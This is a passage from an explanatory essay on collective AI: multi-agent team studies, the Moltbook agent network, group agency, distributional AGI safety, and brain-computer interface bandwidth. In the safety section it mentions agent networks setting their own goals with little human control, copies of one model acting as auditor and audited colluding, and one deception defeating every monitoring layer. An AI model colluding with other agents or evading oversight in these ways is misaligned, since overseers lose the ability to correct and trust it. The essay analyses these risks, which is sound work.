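Copying also does not by itself make a group diverse. Human groups gain both from doing more work at once and from combining different specialities, and Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of near-identical agents can gain from combining specialities. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the answers of a million copies is only about as accurate as averaging those of two independent agents. Developers could make the group more diverse by training copies on different material or mixing models from different companies. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* adds that agents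 should not all belong to one hierarchy, because a cautious manager might stop a strange idea before anyone had developed it. Most such ideas would fail, but in a looser group the failures would not harm the rest of the group. Someone would still have to recognise the good ideas, which is hard when there are millions of bad ones.

Genewein and colleagues rejected an alternative definition, under which adding people to the system changes nothing. That definition could be much harder to meet than the one they chose, because people might still improve an AI system's results long after it had overtaken them.

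That leaves a period between the two thresholds when a machine would already beat tens of thousands of experts but would do better still with people's help. Anyone using the lower threshold would call a single system or an AI collective superintelligent, while a supporter of the network could point out that the most capable system was still a combination of people and machines. The experiments on human-AI teams suggest that this period would be hard to measure, because a badly organised team can do worse than the AI alone even when its people know something useful. A fair test would have to use the best way of combining people and AI, and nobody could be sure of having found it.

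### Teams and single agents on the same budget

A team of ten agents usually does more computing than one agent, and that alone may explain any better results. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this advantage by giving teams and single agents the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. They tested nine models on six kinds of task, in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation.

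The teams took four forms. In an independent team, the agents never talk to one another, and a final step combines their answers. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns and checks the work. In a decentralised team, the members debate with one another. A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its members can also talk among themselves. The table shows the teams' average scores as relative changes from the single agent's.

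| Task | Best form of team | Worst form of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Computer administration | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

The two extremes have a simple explanation. Regulatory filings, news and market data can be read separately, so several agents doing financial analysis can gather more than a single agent working through them in order. In Minecraft, one agent made a wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned each step to a different agent and used up its budget on messages, although the task needed little work. This is Amdahl's law with communication overhead added.

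Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of a task's problems. In their fitted equation, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*P*

where *P* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The benefit is zero when *P* is about 0.17, which corresponds to 45 per cent. The rule is only approximate. Single agents already scored 63 per cent on office tasks, and decentralised teams still improved on that slightly. According to Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, the effect also fails a stricter statistical test.

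If the rule is roughly right, teams stop being worthwhile on some tasks each time models improve, much as happened with teams of people and AI. But people then give the models harder tasks. Superintelligence concerns problems that no single agent can yet solve, and on those every agent working alone scores below 45 per cent. Under the rule, teams could therefore still be worthwhile on many of the hardest problems, provided the problems divide into parts.

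In the study, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These numbers estimate the extra computing that coordination failures caused, so they don't by themselves show that a coordinator is essential. Measured by failed tasks, the teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

Yang and Shi tested the 45 per cent rule on conversations with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Their team had one agent to plan and talk to the customer, another to use the database and a third to advise on company policy. Across about 7,950 conversations, the team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. On average it scored 28 percentage points lower. In the two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, it scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a budget limit,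 the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as much text.

This team was badly handicapped, though. The planner could not see how the database tools worked, and when the database agent was ordered to change records, it failed to do exactly what the order said about three quarters of the time. Yang and Shi prepared a fix but did not rerun the full experiment. Their results show how easily a division of labour can go wrong, but better communication between the planner and the database agent might have prevented much of the loss.

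Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect such losses. Suppose one agent reads a document *X* and sends a message *Y* to a second agent, which gives an answer *Z* based only on that message. A result called the data processing inequality states that

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The second agent cannot recover anything that the first left out, whereas a single agent can go back to the document. In their experiments, which used questions that require several linked facts, single agents matched or beat teams with the same budget for reasoning. The argument assumes that one agent can make good use of everything it has read. When the material is too long for that, dividing it may lose less than giving it all to one agent.

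*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) examines when a fixed budget is better spent on more agents than on a stronger one. As a simplified example, suppose that one agent's budget has to grow sixteenfold to halve its typical error, and that a team divides the same total budget equally among its agents and averages their answers. The table gives the team's typical error as a multiple of the single agent's.

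| Agents sharing the budget | Unrelated errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 1.09 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 2.01 |

In this example, adding agents always helps if their mistakes are unrelated. If the mistakes have a fairly low correlation, a team of four gains a little accuracy, but a team of 256 is twice as inaccurate as one well-funded agent. The case for a large group therefore depends on how different its members are and how quickly extra spending on one agent stops helping. The example leaves out division of labour, which produced the large gains in finance.

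### Two million agents on a social network

These teams were small, and their designers told each agent what to do. *Superminds Test* examined Moltbook, a social network where more than two million AI agents post, comment and vote without such instructions. Evans and colleagues had called Moltbook an "embryonic" glimpse of a society of people and agents. The *Superminds Test* researchers placed their own agents on the network to post problems and observed what happened.

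They required the group to do better than its best member alone. To represent the best member, they used two strong models that power many of Moltbook's agents. The hardest problems were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test at the limits of expert knowledge. Working alone, the two models answered 7.0 and 15.7 per cent correctly. Discussions on Moltbook reached the right answer on 0.14 per cent, mainly because 98.4 per cent of the posts received no comments.

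The group failed the test even on the 35 questions that agents did comment on. The discussions settled on the right answer to three of them, while the two models working alone answered five and seven correctly. About three quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, and many simply praised the question.

The two easier tests help explain why. In one, the researchers posted 103 simple arithmetic problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments, so an agent had to combine them. Moltbook's agents didn't reply to 93 of the problems, but 11 of their 12 attempts at an answer were correct. In the other test, an agent only had to read the last number in a sequence and post the next one. Of the 50 threads, 35 got no reply, and only 6 of the 17 replies continued the sequence correctly.

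The result is strong evidence that numbers alone do not produce collective intelligence. It is much weaker evidence of what two million agents could do if someone gave them a reason to cooperate. Nobody had asked Moltbook's agents to solve problems or rewarded them for it, and two million people on an ordinary social network might also ignore a difficult chemistry question. The test's definition also rules out preset hierarchies, so the centralised teams that beat the single agent by a wide margin at financial analysis would not qualify.

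Evans and colleagues can accept all of this, because they call for institutions as well as agents. But the experiment is evidence against expecting an intelligence explosion merely because trillions of agents will be connected. Someone has to design the connections, and whoever does may gain much control over the group.

### When a group is one agent

Control matters because the single-system hypothesis requires unified direction, which a group can have without being one machine. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* proposes a practical test for whether a group counts as one agent. It does if treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal predicts what it does. The prediction must also hold when somebody changes the members or their circumstances, because almost any past behaviour will fit some goal in hindsight.

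The simplest example is actor-critic, a common machine learning design. The critic estimates how much reward an action will bring, and the actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly. The actor's goal is a high rating and the critic's is an accurate estimate, so neither has the reward itself as its goal, but together they behave just like one agent that does. A developer who inspected the two parts separately could miss the goal of the whole system.

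The researchers also simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who vote on how much their country should pollute. Each citizen's satisfaction is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *q* is the country's own pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* differ from person to person. The first term is the benefit of polluting, and the others are its costs. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tested whether they could predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one person with a similar formula.

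In this simulation, whether it made sense to say that a country wanted something depended on the rule for combining its citizens' votes. When the citizens chose the median preference, the country-level model removed 89 per cent of the error that came from ignoring the changes. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves system, in which voters state how much they value each outcome and pay the cost their vote imposes on others, it removed 95 per cent. When one randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, the model was 9 per cent worse than ignoring the changes.

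Researchers might run a similar test on AI agents by changing some members' instructions and checking whether the others adjust as a shared goal would predict. The simulation shows only that the method works on simple, artificial voters. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* also proves that, under certain conditions, a group whose members never adjust to their surroundings cannot be an agent in any useful sense. Moltbook, where most messages get no reply, is probably closer to that case than to a super-agent. A company's centralised team is a better candidate, and greater unity would make it more useful to its owner.

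However, a group's unity is separate from its ability. The five countries could be agents without being clever, and a market can solve problems that no single trader could, even while its members disagree about almost everything. A group of AI agents could therefore become superintelligent before it became unified, or become unified later without its members improving.

### Making a network of agents safe

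Most AI safety methods train, test or monitor one model at a time. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) warns that these methods could miss the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues think AGI may first appear as a patchwork of agents, none of which is generally intelligent by itself. For example, a coordinator might ask one agent to find a company's filings, another to extract the figures and a third to analyse the trends. If enough agents can find and hire one another, the network could eventually do any task a person can.

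They expect this mainly for economic reasons. The best models are too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will buy cheaper agents that are good enough and software that sends each job to the right one. Standard ways for agents to communicate would make them easier to combine.

People's role in this network is uncertain. Tomašev and colleagues expect them mainly to direct and check the work, but they also consider a network that sets its own objectives and hires people for narrow or physical tasks. They would still count such a network as AGI in a weaker sense. It would include people, as Evans and colleagues hope, but give them little control over what it did.

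There might be no single moment when a patchwork of agents became AGI, and no company that could announce it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking which tasks groups of agents can routinely do that no single member can do alone. They also suggest watching for "intelligence cores", stable groups of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. The change could be sudden if somebody introduced a much better coordinator, since all the necessary skills might already be in the network.

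The proposal has four layers of protection: well-designed markets, safety requirements for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The market would keep agents apart from the open internet and real financial systems, and a person might have to approve an action before it affected anything outside the market. Several layers are much better than one if they fail for different reasons. If each layer independently misses a tenth of dangerous events, all four miss only one in 10,000. But if the same deception defeats every layer, the four together could still miss one in ten.

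The separation may also be hard to achieve. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper by Tomašev and others, argues that the world is drifting towards an unplanned agent economy that has no firm boundary with the human one. Firms would have to act together to change this. A firm that isolated its agents and waited for people to approve their actions would be slower than a competitor that did neither, so voluntary restraint is unlikely to last.

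Some people would prefer to avoid a network because they think it is easier to make one system safe than to understand an economy of them. Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, reply that even a single system would have to deal with people, institutions and other software once it was in use. If its goals were slightly wrong, nothing else would be powerful enough to correct it. This is a good argument against relying on one system, but a network provides backup only if its members fail in different ways.

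Evans and colleagues propose checks and balances among agents, which they compare to the judge, lawyers and jury in a courtroom, where the roles matter more than who fills them. But if copies of one model filled every role, they would provide little protection against that model's mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues point out that copies may have fewer conflicts of interest within a group. That would also make it easier for an auditor and the agent it audits to collude against everyone else.

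One system could still come to dominate a network that starts out healthy. An intelligence core could attract more and more of the work until the other agents depended on it. Trivedi and colleagues themselves list monopoly among the expected results when competition stops rewarding cooperation. If AI research speeds itself up, one member of the network could also pull far ahead of the rest, as Goertzel predicted for an AGI that used the global brain as an incubator.

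Cheaper AI could encourage the same outcome. Suppose a task costs $1 with the best general model and 10 cents with a specialised agent, but finding and checking the specialist costs another 20 cents. The specialist is still cheaper, at 30 cents in total. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of a given level of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. After one such fall, the general model would cost about 8 cents and the specialist just under 1 cent, a saving of about 7 cents. Unless finding and checking the specialist costs less than that, the customer would save money by giving everything to the general model.

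## How closely human minds can be connected to networks, 1999 to 2026

Copies of an AI agent can share memories directly, while people have to put what they know into words. Turchin and Vinge both imagined connections close enough to remove this disadvantage. A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or does both. By late 2026 such devices let some paralysed people type and move a cursor, but nobody had used one to think faster than other people.

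### Reading from the brain

Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses called spikes, and an electrode inside the brain can detect the spikes of the few neurons closest to it. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp, so it needs no surgery, but it picks up only the blurred activity of very large numbers of neurons at once.

Software then has to learn what the signals mean. Someone who can't move his arm watches a cursor travel to a series of targets and tries to move along with it. The software counts spikes during each movement and looks for the weights that best reproduce the cursor's path. A simple decoder has the form

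*v* = *w*₁*r*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ + *b*

where *v* is the cursor's speed to the right, *r*ᵢ is the firing rate of neuron *i*, *w*ᵢ is the weight for that neuron and *b* is a constant. Suppose one neuron fires faster when the person tries to move right, and another fires more slowly. The software gives the first a positive weight and the second a negative one. Once the decoder is running, the person sees where the cursor goes and corrects it, so the return signal usually arrives through the eyes.

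In 1999 John Chapin, Miguel Nicolelis and colleagues showed that rats' brain signals could control a robot arm in real time. They trained rats to press a lever that moved a robot arm carrying water, then let signals from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, drive the arm instead. Four of the six rats got water this way, and with practice they often stopped moving the paw they had used on the lever.

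A decoder can work with a tiny sample of neurons because many neurons in the motor cortex carry overlapping information about the same movement. According to Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), a post by a company developing a rival technology, 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain. That is enough to steer a cursor, but thoughts are spread much more widely across the brain.

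Recording more of the brain would also pick up much that the person never meant to say. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a word can be active in the brain as one of several candidates, and that people prepare actions and then cancel them. The decoder can detect all of this without distinguishing the parts the person wants to express. Good prediction reduces the number of choices the person has to make, but somebody still has to take the time to confirm the machine's guess.

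### Why writing is harder

A device that writes to the brain has to produce the right activity in the right neurons. An electrical pulse excites whatever lies near the electrode, including neurons that would normally fire at different times. Errors are also harder to correct than when a device reads from the brain. A user can see that a cursor has gone the wrong way, but a device that stimulates the brain cannot easily detect what the user experienced.

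In 2014 Bostrom raised the deeper difficulty that each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, whereas computers use standard formats that let them exchange files. A pattern of brain activity that means "Paris" to one person may mean nothing to another. But he allowed that a brain with a permanent implant might gradually learn to interpret the implant's signals.

A cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve through about twenty electrodes, and many deaf people learn to understand speech with one. It works partly because the inner ear arranges sounds by pitch, so engineers know roughly where each signal should go. Restoring vision has been much harder. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews retinal implants that used signals from a camera to stimulate surviving cells in the eyes of blind people. After decades of work, all the patients remained legally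 blind, and the main companies had gone out of business.

Nobody has a comparable map for knowledge or skills. Jiang gives the example of copying a pianist's ability into someone else. The copied pattern would have to fit the recipient's hands, muscles, hearing and ways of correcting mistakes, all of which differ from the pianist's. Stimulation might speed up learning, but the recipient would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether factual knowledge would be easier to write into a brain.

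### What linked brains have exchanged

A brain-to-brain interface combines a device that reads from one brain with a device that writes into another. Miguel Pais-Vieira, Nicolelis and colleagues reported the first one in 2013, and *When “I” becomes “We”* describes the design. An "encoder" rat saw a light above one of two levers and pressed that lever for a reward. Electrodes recorded activity in its motor cortex, and a computer converted the activity into electrical pulses delivered to the motor cortex of a "decoder" rat, which had the same two levers but no light. The encoder got an extra reward whenever the decoder chose correctly, so it had a reason to produce clear signals. The best decoders chose correctly about 70 per cent of the time with the link, but decoders did no better than chance without it. The link also worked over the internet between North Carolina and Brazil.

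Accuracy makes such links look better than they are. If a sender passes on one of two equally likely choices, and the receiver gets it right with probability *p*, the information in bits is

*I* = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This gives 1 bit for perfect accuracy and 0 for guessing. At 70 per cent it gives 0.12 bits, so the decoder rat learned about an eighth as much from each message as it would have from seeing the light.

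Another experiment came closer to sharing learning between animals. *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* reports that Deadwyler and colleagues recorded activity from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, in rats that had learned a short-term memory task. Stimulating untrained rats with the recorded patterns improved their performance. This is evidence that some useful patterns carry over between animals, though improving performance on one task is far from copying a memory.

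In 2015, researchers linked the brains of more than two animals and coined the word "brainet" for such links, according to *The Hypothesis of Connecting Two Spinal Cords*. In one experiment, three monkeys jointly moved a virtual arm in three dimensions. Each monkey controlled only two of the dimensions, and a computer combined their motor signals. The monkeys cooperated through the shared task, seeing the arm on a screen and receiving juice when it reached the target, and no device sent signals into their brains.

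In humans, researchers have mostly avoided surgery. *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* begins with the hope of sharing things that are hard to put into words, such as how a skilled violinist moves her fingers. The experiment tested three pairs of people using a simple computer game. The sender could see the game and imagined moving a hand to fire a cannon. When the EEG detected this, a magnetic coil over the receiver's motor cortex made the receiver's hand jerk onto a touchpad. Accuracy ranged from 25 to 83 per cent across the pairs. The interface triggered the hand movement but did not convey the sender's reasons for firing.

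In 2014 Carles Grau and colleagues sent the words "hola" and "ciao" from India to France by encoding the letters as zeros and ones. The sender imagined moving his hands for one digit and his feet for the other, and magnetic pulses made the receivers see a flash of light for one digit and nothing for the other. The system sent about two bits a minute and got about 15 per cent of them wrong. The receivers reported flashes, which had to be decoded into letters, and did not experience the word "hola" itself.

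*BrainNet* (2018) connected five groups of three people. In each group, two senders watched a falling block in a game like Tetris and decided whether the receiver should turn it. They answered by looking at one of two lights flashing at different speeds, which produce different rhythms in the EEG. The receiver could not see where the block had to fit. A magnetic pulse that made the receiver see a flash meant "turn it", and a weaker pulse meant "leave it". The receiver weighed both senders' advice and answered through a third EEG. The senders then saw the result and could advise a correction.

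The groups decided correctly 81.25 per cent of the time, which is about 0.3 bits per decision by the formula above. When the researchers deliberately corrupted one sender's messages, the receivers learned to trust the other sender. This is a real but very small example of collective judgement over a brain-to-brain link. However, the EEG only detected which light a sender was looking at, so two buttons and a lamp would have carried the same messages faster and with fewer mistakes.

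*BrainNet*'s mixture of people and computers looks like a small global brain, and some engineers already plan larger ones. *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes an "Internet of Brains" that would let people communicate directly and share their thinking, and argues that it will need the speed of future mobile networks. The experiments give little reason to think that mobile networks are the obstacle. *Direct Communication Between Brains*, a systematic review, found that even the more elaborate uses sent only binary information.

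### Implants in late 2026

Brain implants read brain signals much more clearly than EEG does. The best-known implants come from Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how a surgeon removes a small piece of skull and a robot inserts very fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex. The first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, had the operation on 28 January 2024. Before that, he had used a stick in his mouth to tap a screen.

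Neuralink reported that Arbaugh reached 8 bits a second at selecting targets with a cursor, compared with about 10 for its own engineers using a mouse. Some of the implant's threads had pulled out of his brain tissue in the weeks after surgery, which slowed him down until the company improved the software. The loss of threads shows that it is uncertain how long a good implant will last.

By November 2026 Neuralink counted more than 30 participants. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had just approved the company's first pivotal trial, a large, late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. The trial, called LINK, is for people with ALS, a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Neuralink had not said how many people the trial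 would include or how long it would run. The implant itself was still experimental, since the FDA had approved only the study.

The range of things people can control with brain implants has grown faster than the number of people who have them. In July 2026 Neuralink released a video of a participant driving an electric wheelchair and adjusting its seat by intention alone, according to 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026), a Chinese report on the company. The video is good evidence that this can be done once, but little evidence of how often it fails. A separate study, CONVOY, is testing control of a robotic arm.

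Academic trials have published more about speech. Zheng and Meister cite an implant that decoded intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute in 2021 and another that decoded intended speech at up to 62 words a minute in 2023. In a later trial at the University of California, Davis, a man with ALS talked through an implant for more than 248 hours over about eight months. He averaged about 32 words a minute, and the system got 97.5 per cent of the words right. It was slower than the 2023 implant but much more useful for everyday conversation.

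Neuralink's competitors make different compromises between safety and the detail of the signals they record. Synchron puts its electrodes into the brain through a vein, which avoids opening the skull but leaves them further from the neurons. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film on the surface of the brain. In 2025 the FDA cleared it for up to 30 days of use, mainly to help doctors map brain activity. Paradromics, which uses electrodes inside the brain, received permission in late 2025 for a small trial aimed at restoring speech.

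Other companies want to avoid implants in brain tissue. Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, announced its plans in January 2026 with about $250 million in funding, some of it from OpenAI. It hopes to use ultrasound and specially designed molecules to communicate with neurons. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* that Bridge Neurotech is also working on ultrasound without surgery and raised $13.5 million in October. Aleph has published a detailed ultrasound image of the blood vessels in a living human brain, taken through the intact skull. It plans to infer neural activity from blood flow, which would cover far more of the brain than electrodes do. But blood flow takes seconds to respond to neural activity, so this method is likely to be better at showing what someone is thinking about than at following rapid speech.

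### The case for merging

Musk sees helping paralysed people as a step towards a larger goal. He expects AI to become far more capable than people and worries that people will be left behind. He says we have "a bandwidth problem", because fingers are too slow to communicate what a person thinks. He thinks a fast enough interface would make people "symbiotic with AI". Licklider had used the same word in 1960 for a partnership between people and computers, but they communicated through ordinary displays and controls.

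Altman made a related case in a 2017 essay, also called *The Merge*. He thought that two species competing to be dominant would come into conflict, and that merging with AI was probably humanity's best outcome. He thought the merge had already begun, since phones and social media were shaping what people did and felt. He suggested it could take the form of electrodes or simply a close friendship with a chatbot.

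Altman's argument depends on people and machines coming to share interests, which a faster connection would not guarantee. Musk's depends on communication being people's main limitation. Arbaugh's implant sends his intended movements to a computer, but the computer's replies reach him through his eyes and ears, as they would anyone else. This is a looser connection than Vance describes when he writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain".

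In 2014 Bostrom gave two reasons for doubting that healthy people would gain much from brain implants. The first was that surgery can cause infection, bleeding and other complications, while people can already get most of the benefits by using the internet through screens and keyboards. The second was that getting data into the brain faster would do little to speed up thinking, because the brain would still have to make sense of the data. The eye already sends the brain millions of bits a second, and a large part of the brain has evolved to interpret them. To handle much more, nearly the whole brain would need an upgrade, and Bostrom pointed out that an artificial replacement for the whole brain would be artificial general intelligence.

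### How long it takes to convey a book

Zheng and Meister put numbers on the limit that Bostrom described. They estimate the information in a person's behaviour as the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes, divided by the time it took to select one. In a memory contest called Speed Cards, competitors study a shuffled pack and then recall its order. There are about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and the 2018 record-holder studied the pack for 12.74 seconds, so the rate is

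226 bits / 12.74 s ≈ 18 bits per second

A fast typist hits 10 keys a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Typing random characters does not raise the rate, because typists slow down sharply without familiar patterns. Across twelve activities, estimates of the rate run from about 5 to 50 bits a second, and Zheng and Meister use 10 as a round figure.

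A book of 100,000 words has about 500,000 characters and so contains about 500,000 bits. At 10 bits a second, a person who already knows every word needs 50,000 seconds, or nearly 14 hours, to convey it. The table compares other channels on the same basis. The figure for the language model is based on taking in 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, with each token worth three quarters of a word. Real speeds vary a great deal with the model and hardware.

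| Channel | Bits per second | Time for the book |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-to-brain link from India to France, 2014 | 0.03 | 174 days |
| Handwriting implant, 2021 | 1.5 | 3.9 days |
| Speech implant, 2023 | 5 | 27 hours |
| Fast typing | 10 | 14 hours |
| Speaking at lecture pace | 13 | 10 hours |
| Reading | 28 to 45 | 3 to 5 hours |
| A language model's input | 37,500 | 13 seconds |

Some of the slower interfaces are cheap and need no surgery. *Symbiotic Brain-Machine Drawing via Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) describes a system that identifies which of ten flickering targets someone is looking at. Each choice takes four seconds, so even with perfect accuracy the system can carry only 0.83 bits a second (log₂(10)/4). In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, a mouse carried 4.78 to 6.37 bits a second and the brain-computer interface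 only 0.32 to 0.47.

A model that reads 3,750 times as fast as a person can type will spend most of any conversation waiting for input. The best implants of 2026 would not shorten that wait for a healthy person, because they are no faster than a keyboard. How much a better implant could shorten it depends on whether the fingers or the brain limit typing speed.

### A slow cable and a slow brain

Let *C* be the rate at which an interface can carry what a person wants to express, and *B* the rate at which the brain can form it. The rate the person achieves is at most the smaller of the two:

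*R* ≤ min(*C*, *B*)

If *B* is 10 bits a second, a perfect interface could make someone who writes through an implant at 1.5 bits a second more than six times as fast, but a typist already working at 10 would gain nothing. The success of implants for paralysed people is therefore no reason to expect the same improvement in everyone else. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit, and that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it".

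Zheng and Meister measured people who were using their bodies, so they may have measured *C* after all. Their best evidence against this comes from blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, in which a competitor studies the cube, then covers his eyes and solves it. One record-holder needed about 5.5 seconds to study a cube with about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, which is 11.8 bits a second with almost no demand on the hands. If fingers were the main limit, studying the cube should have taken far less time than solving it, but the competitors usually split their time about equally between the two.

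This makes a hidden stream of thought running thousands of times faster than speech very unlikely, but it doesn't prove that *B* is exactly 10. Jiang notes that nobody has directly measured how fast plans form inside the brain. The estimates also cover only tasks with a clear right answer. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist quoted in Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), called the results for conscious tasks "airtight" but thought unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. An interface might carry signals from those faster processes, but it's unclear how transmitting information about balance would help someone keep up with an AI system.

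A larger gain would come from thinking about several things at once. The senses process enormous amounts of information in parallel, but people can follow only one conversation at a party, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Zheng and Meister suspect that this limit goes back to early animals, which had to choose one direction to swim in. An implant that let someone pursue a thousand lines of thought at 10 bits a second each would raise the total to 10,000 bits a second. Nobody knows how to build such an implant, because the cause of the limit is unknown.

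### What the senses take in

Matt Angle, who heads Paradromics and therefore has a commercial interest in rich interfaces, argues that a low rate of decisions does not make them pointless. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he describes a game in which a player throws a basketball to the left when a screen shows a cat and to the right when it shows a dog. Each picture requires only a one-bit decision, but the player also sees the whole scene, feels the ball and continually adjusts his throw. A computer could reduce the game to announcing "cat" and letting a robot throw, but the player would lose most of what he wanted from it.

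Angle is right that people want more from an interface than efficiency. Zheng and Meister suggest describing scenes to blind people in words instead of implanting electrodes. That may well work better for finding a chair, but someone who wants to see his children again would hardly consider it a substitute.

Angle also explains why an implant may need to record far more data than a person can express. A camera must take a sharp picture to read a number plate, even though the number itself takes only a few bytes. Similarly, a device may need thousands of electrodes to find the 10 bits a second that matter. More electrodes can make the interface more accurate and less tiring without raising *B*.

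The data rates of the senses support Angle's case more than Musk's. The cone cells in one eye can carry about 1.6 billion bits a second, and the optic nerve passes on up to about 100 million. Zheng and Meister estimate that an average neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits a second. If an implant could deliver that much through each of 1,000 electrodes, it would deliver 10,000 bits a second in total, one ten-thousandth of what the optic nerve can carry. For someone with working eyes, a good screen is a much faster connection to AI than any implant of 2026, but a person still takes in only a few dozen bits a second from a page of text.

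### What a few decisions are worth

A better defence of human participation is that people may not need much bandwidth to contribute. Choosing one of a thousand research projects takes 10 bits, which a person can convey in about a second. If that choice determines what a million AI agents do for the next month, it could be worth more than everything the person types in a year. The employees in the imaginary data centre contributed mainly through choices like this.

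But to make such a choice well, a person has to understand the options. Suppose a person must approve or reject a 10,000-word report from an AI system. At Zheng and Meister's reading rates, reading it would take about 20 to 30 minutes, and sending the answer would take a fraction of a second. An implant that transmitted the answer instantly would therefore save almost no time. A good summary could save most of the reading time, but the person would then depend on its author, probably another AI.

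A network can also add people instead of trying to make each of them faster. Eight billion people at 10 bits a second each together produce 80 billion bits a second, which a single modern optical fibre can carry. If a million agents each needed one decision a day, and each decision took a person half an hour, 62,500 people working eight-hour days could make them all using ordinary screens.

By Amdahl's law, adding people does not speed up work in which each decision depends on the last. An AI system running at 50 times human speed could do the equivalent of 25 hours of human work during each half-hour wait for a person's decision, so a company that lets it continue without asking would work much faster than one that keeps the person involved.

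## What joining a network would mean for the person, 1998 to 2026

Some philosophers think a notebook can become part of its owner's mind. One makes a different claim, that many people are already parts of a larger system because they carry phones. Neither claim depends on a brain implant.

### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) argued that a mind can include things outside the skull. In one of their examples, a Tetris player has to judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap. Turning the shape in one's head takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to select the button, and players often do this just to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a player whose neural implant turns the shape as fast as the button does. They argued that if turning the shape with the implant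 is part of the player's thinking, turning it with the button is too, since the main difference is whether it happens inside or outside the skull.

The philosopher Brie Gertler separates this claim about processing from a more contentious one about beliefs. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he takes everywhere, and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she remembered. They give four reasons why the notebook qualifies:

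- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get the information easily.
- He automatically believes what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

They were less sure that the last condition was necessary, because people may pick up some beliefs without noticing. In 1998 they expected the internet to fail several of the conditions, except perhaps for someone who was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Far more people fit that description in 2026, so it is now less clear whether the internet fails those conditions.

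| Condition | Search engine | Personal AI that keeps notes on its user | Memory implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used whenever relevant | Often | Often, by heavy users | Yes |
| Easy to get at | Yes, with a phone and a signal | Yes, with a phone and a signal | Yes, while it works |
| Automatically believed | Often, for simple facts | Often, though models make things up | Probably |
| Accepted in the past | Rarely | Yes for the user's own notes, no for new answers | Yes, if it stores what the user learned |

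A search engine mostly finds pages that its user has never read, so using one is more like asking a well-informed stranger than remembering. A personal AI is a mixed case. Suppose a woman tells it about her sister's nut allergy, and a year later it reminds her as she orders a cake. The stored fact works much like an entry in Otto's notebook. If the AI then recommends a bakery she has never heard of, it acts as an adviser. Clark and Chalmers thought that even another person, such as a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite dishes, could hold some of one's beliefs, but this requires a lot of trust and reliance.

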